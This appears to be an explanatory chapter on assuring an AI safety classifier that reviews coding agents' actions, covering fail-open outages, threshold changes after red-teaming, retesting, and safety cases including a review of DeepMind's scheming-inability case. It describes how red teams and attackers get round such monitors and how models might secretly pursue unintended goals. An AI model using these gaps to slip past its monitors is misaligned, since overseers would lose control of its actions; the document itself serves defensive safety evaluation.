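Microsoft's filter for its Azure OpenAI service failed open, at least in October 2024. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, if the filter was down or too slow, the user's request went through unfiltered and the response data included an error message. A customer whose software ignored that message would not have known that the request was unfiltered.

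According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action when it asks Anthropic's server for a review and receives no verdict. But when the classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify it. The risk is smaller in this case because each of the helper's actions has already gone through the usual checks.

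Failing closed can be very disruptive. In November 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file used by the bot detector at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The file doubled in size, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare then decided that if such a file was corrupt, its systems should return to a version known to work or let traffic through without a bot score. That is sensible for bot detection, since letting some bots through for an hour usually does less harm than shutting everyone out.

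For the company, 99.5% uptime means about 3.6 hours of outages a month. If the outages happen at random, failing closed raises overall protection only from 64.5% to 64.8%. If a fifth of the dangerous actions arrive during outages, it raises protection from 52% to 65%, so failing closed is most valuable when an attacker can cause the outage. But if failing closed frustrates developers and they switch off the classifier for 5% of the work it covers, protection falls to 62%, which is worse than failing open with random outages.

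During an outage, the company could apply different rules to different commands, blocking any that touch live customer data and asking developers to approve the rest.

### Assumptions that connect the stages

The product also assumes that nothing important changed between the stages that supplied its factors.

| What has to stay the same | How it might change |
|---|---|
| Version | Claude Code's classifier normally runs on the model Claude Sonnet 5, but switches to another if that one is unavailable |
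| Threshold | Somebody raises it to reduce false alarms |
| Inputs | The live system shortens long commands that the test files contained in full |
| Surrounding system | A database change alters a file that the component reads, as at Cloudflare |
| Kind of threat | The tests covered agents' accidents, and then an attacker arrives |

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) recommends writing down such assumptions and monitoring them in use. In one example, a pedestrian detector is intended only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The company could similarly record which model made each decision, and send an alert when agents start using a tool that the tests did not include.

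#### Raising the threshold after red-teaming

Suppose a red team tested the classifier on 300 dangerous actions at a threshold of 0.50, and the classifier caught 240. In shadow mode it then flagged 4,000 harmless actions a day, so the company raised the threshold to 0.70.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions flagged per day | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 1.2% |
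| Red-team cases caught, out of 300 | 240 | 180 |
| Recall on those cases | 80% | 60% |
| Overall protection | 64% | 48% |

The figures from shadow mode have all improved. If the company kept using the old recall of 80%, it would report overall protection of 64% when the true figure was 48%. Fewer interruptions might improve the response to each flag, but even a perfect response would raise protection only to 54%.

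If the company kept the score for each red-team case, it can calculate the new recall without running more tests. But 60% may still overestimate recall against attackers who adapt. The red team had to get its scores below 0.50, so it probably abandoned methods that only lowered them to 0.60. Those methods now work, and attackers can develop them further, so the company needs another round of red-teaming.

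Lowering the threshold would require less retesting. The classifier would still catch the same 240 cases and perhaps more, so the company could keep 80% as a cautious estimate for cases like these. It would need to remeasure only the false positives and the burden on users.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Recall, including red-teaming |
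| Lower threshold | False positive rate and burden on users |
| New classifier model or instructions | Recall, red-teaming, replay, and a short period in shadow mode |
| New tool for the agents | Coverage, and recall on dangerous uses of that tool |
| New model running the agents | Flag rate, recall on the actions it attempts, and what it does after a block |
| New group of users | False positive rate and burden on users, first in shadow mode |
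| New servers or network | Speed and uptime, and whether known dangerous actions still get flagged |
| New method of attack | Red-teaming with that method and variations on it |

Improvements, including those Anthropic made to auto mode after outside red-teaming, also need new tests. For every update, developers using AMLAS repeat the whole deployment stage, including the tests of how the component works within the larger system.

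A small change does not always justify a full set of tests. If the company only moves the classifier to faster servers, it has little reason to hire a red team again. It should still rerun some of the old dangerous cases on the new servers, because a fault in the move could change the classifier's answers.

### Writing the argument as a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The writer of a safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

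At the original threshold, the main claim might be that this version of the classifier prevents at least 60% of the dangerous actions that the company's agents attempt.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of dangerous actions reach the classifier | Study of the design, and an audit of actions that bypassed it | Supported for known tools |
| It is working when at least 99.5% of those arrive | Shadow mode, and hourly test commands | Supported if outages are unrelated to danger |
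| It catches at least 75% of cases like the red team's | 240 caught out of 300 | Supported if the cases are independent |
| Dangerous actions in use are no harder to catch than the red team's | None | Unsupported |
| At least 90% of flagged dangerous actions do no harm | Follow-up of blocked actions in the limited release | Weakly supported, because few were dangerous |
| The version, threshold and surrounding system have not changed | Records of each decision and update | Supported |

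The fourth claim connects the test to real use, and better evidence for the other claims cannot replace it. An audit could support it, but only if reviewers found enough real misses. Otherwise the company should weaken its main claim from "at least 60%" to "better than what we do now", which is much easier to defend. If recall in use were half the test figure, overall protection would be 32%, still about three times the roughly 10% that its developers' approvals stop now.

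#### Published safety cases

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical chatbot that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm. It follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which end with a safety case.

The developer in the example tests some safeguards separately and then combines the results. Banning red-teamers' accounts would leave them less time to find weaknesses, so they keep their accounts in the main test. For each ban they would have received, the developer adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

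The developer then turns the red team's effort into an estimate of harm. If an attacker needs r answers, and could get Q answers a day without safeguards, the project takes

r ÷ Q + E(r) days

where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days. The project then takes 80 days instead of 20. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards stop five-sixths of those who would otherwise have got all the answers. This addresses a problem with counting discoveries per attempt, which gives no estimate of harm. But it requires experts to estimate how many people would try and how long they would persist, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such figures are highly uncertain.

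They also simulate the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below it. The company cannot count on such a delay, because one missed command can delete a database in seconds.

Clymer and colleagues' argument has the same weak point as the company's, because its claim that the test requests resemble those of real attackers depends on expert judgment. During the test, the developer also repairs weaknesses after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, but in real use only every 24 hours. This difference looks less cautious than Clymer and colleagues suggest. They call it conservative because amateurs would not benefit from more than three answers a day, but if that is wrong, the test makes the safeguards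 look stronger than they are.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone trying to hide anything.

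AMLAS is a process for collecting safety evidence about machine-learning components while developers build them. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses AMLAS to present a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The process requires 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS covers only the component and assumes somebody has already set the right safety requirements for the whole system, so the company would still have to show that preventing 60% of dangerous actions is enough.

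#### Criticism of safety cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In his official report on the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The engineer Nancy Leveson has made similar criticisms, including that companies often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer improve anything.

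Hawkins accepts that these problems occur but blames them on poor practice. In his method, the people writing the argument stop after each level, look for reasons it might be wrong and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the owners update it as the system changes. He also points out that Haddon-Cave thought a properly prepared safety case would have saved the Nimrod.

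AI developers have faced a similar dispute. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired. They criticize AI developers for arguing for a system's safety only at release. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument.

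The defense is plausible, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the method. Hawkins and Habli both helped write AMLAS. With their colleague Rob Alexander, they have acknowledged that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection, though they reject others, such as the charge that developers only ever write safety cases at the end.

A practical remedy is to have somebody argue the opposite. Barrett and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases", each arguing that a central part of DeepMind's case was unjustified. Their whole review took six people about a day a week for three months. The company could ask one developer who did not build the classifier to spend a few days on a counter-case, starting with the claim marked "unsupported".

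### Choosing what to do

The company has already written down the results it requires, so it can compare them with the evidence and choose among five decisions.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Evidence supports every required claim, including the claims about real use |
| Proceed with limits | An important claim is uncertain, but the company can restrict the component to work where it can repair the damage from a miss |
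| Add an independent safeguard | The component helps, but overall protection is too low |
| Repeat a test | Something has changed since the test, or a better result could change the decision |
| Stop | A required claim is false, or a miss could cause harm that the company cannot accept or limit |

On the evidence so far, the company should proceed with limits. It can let the classifier replace developers' approvals where backups exist, because even 32% protection would be an improvement there. It should keep the careful human review of commands that touch the customer database.

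A second safeguard, such as a limit on which files an agent can reach, could help more than another round of testing. The classifier and the response to its flags let through about 36% of dangerous actions. If a second safeguard stopped half of those, the overall share stopped would rise from 64% to 82%. If it missed mostly the same actions and stopped only a tenth of them, the share would rise to 68%. The company should test the second safeguard on actions that the first one missed.

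More testing is worthwhile only if it could change what the company does. Narrowing the estimate of recall from 75–84% to 78–82% would not change either decision above, but finding out whether recall in use is 80% or 40% could lead the company to extend the classifier to riskier work or to pay for a second safeguard.

Some risk will remain whatever the company chooses, and somebody has to accept it. Feakins and colleagues describe the British standard for such decisions, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this standard, the person responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Requiring approval for commands that touch live customer data interrupts work a few times a day and could prevent the loss of the database, so the company would struggle to justify a release without it.
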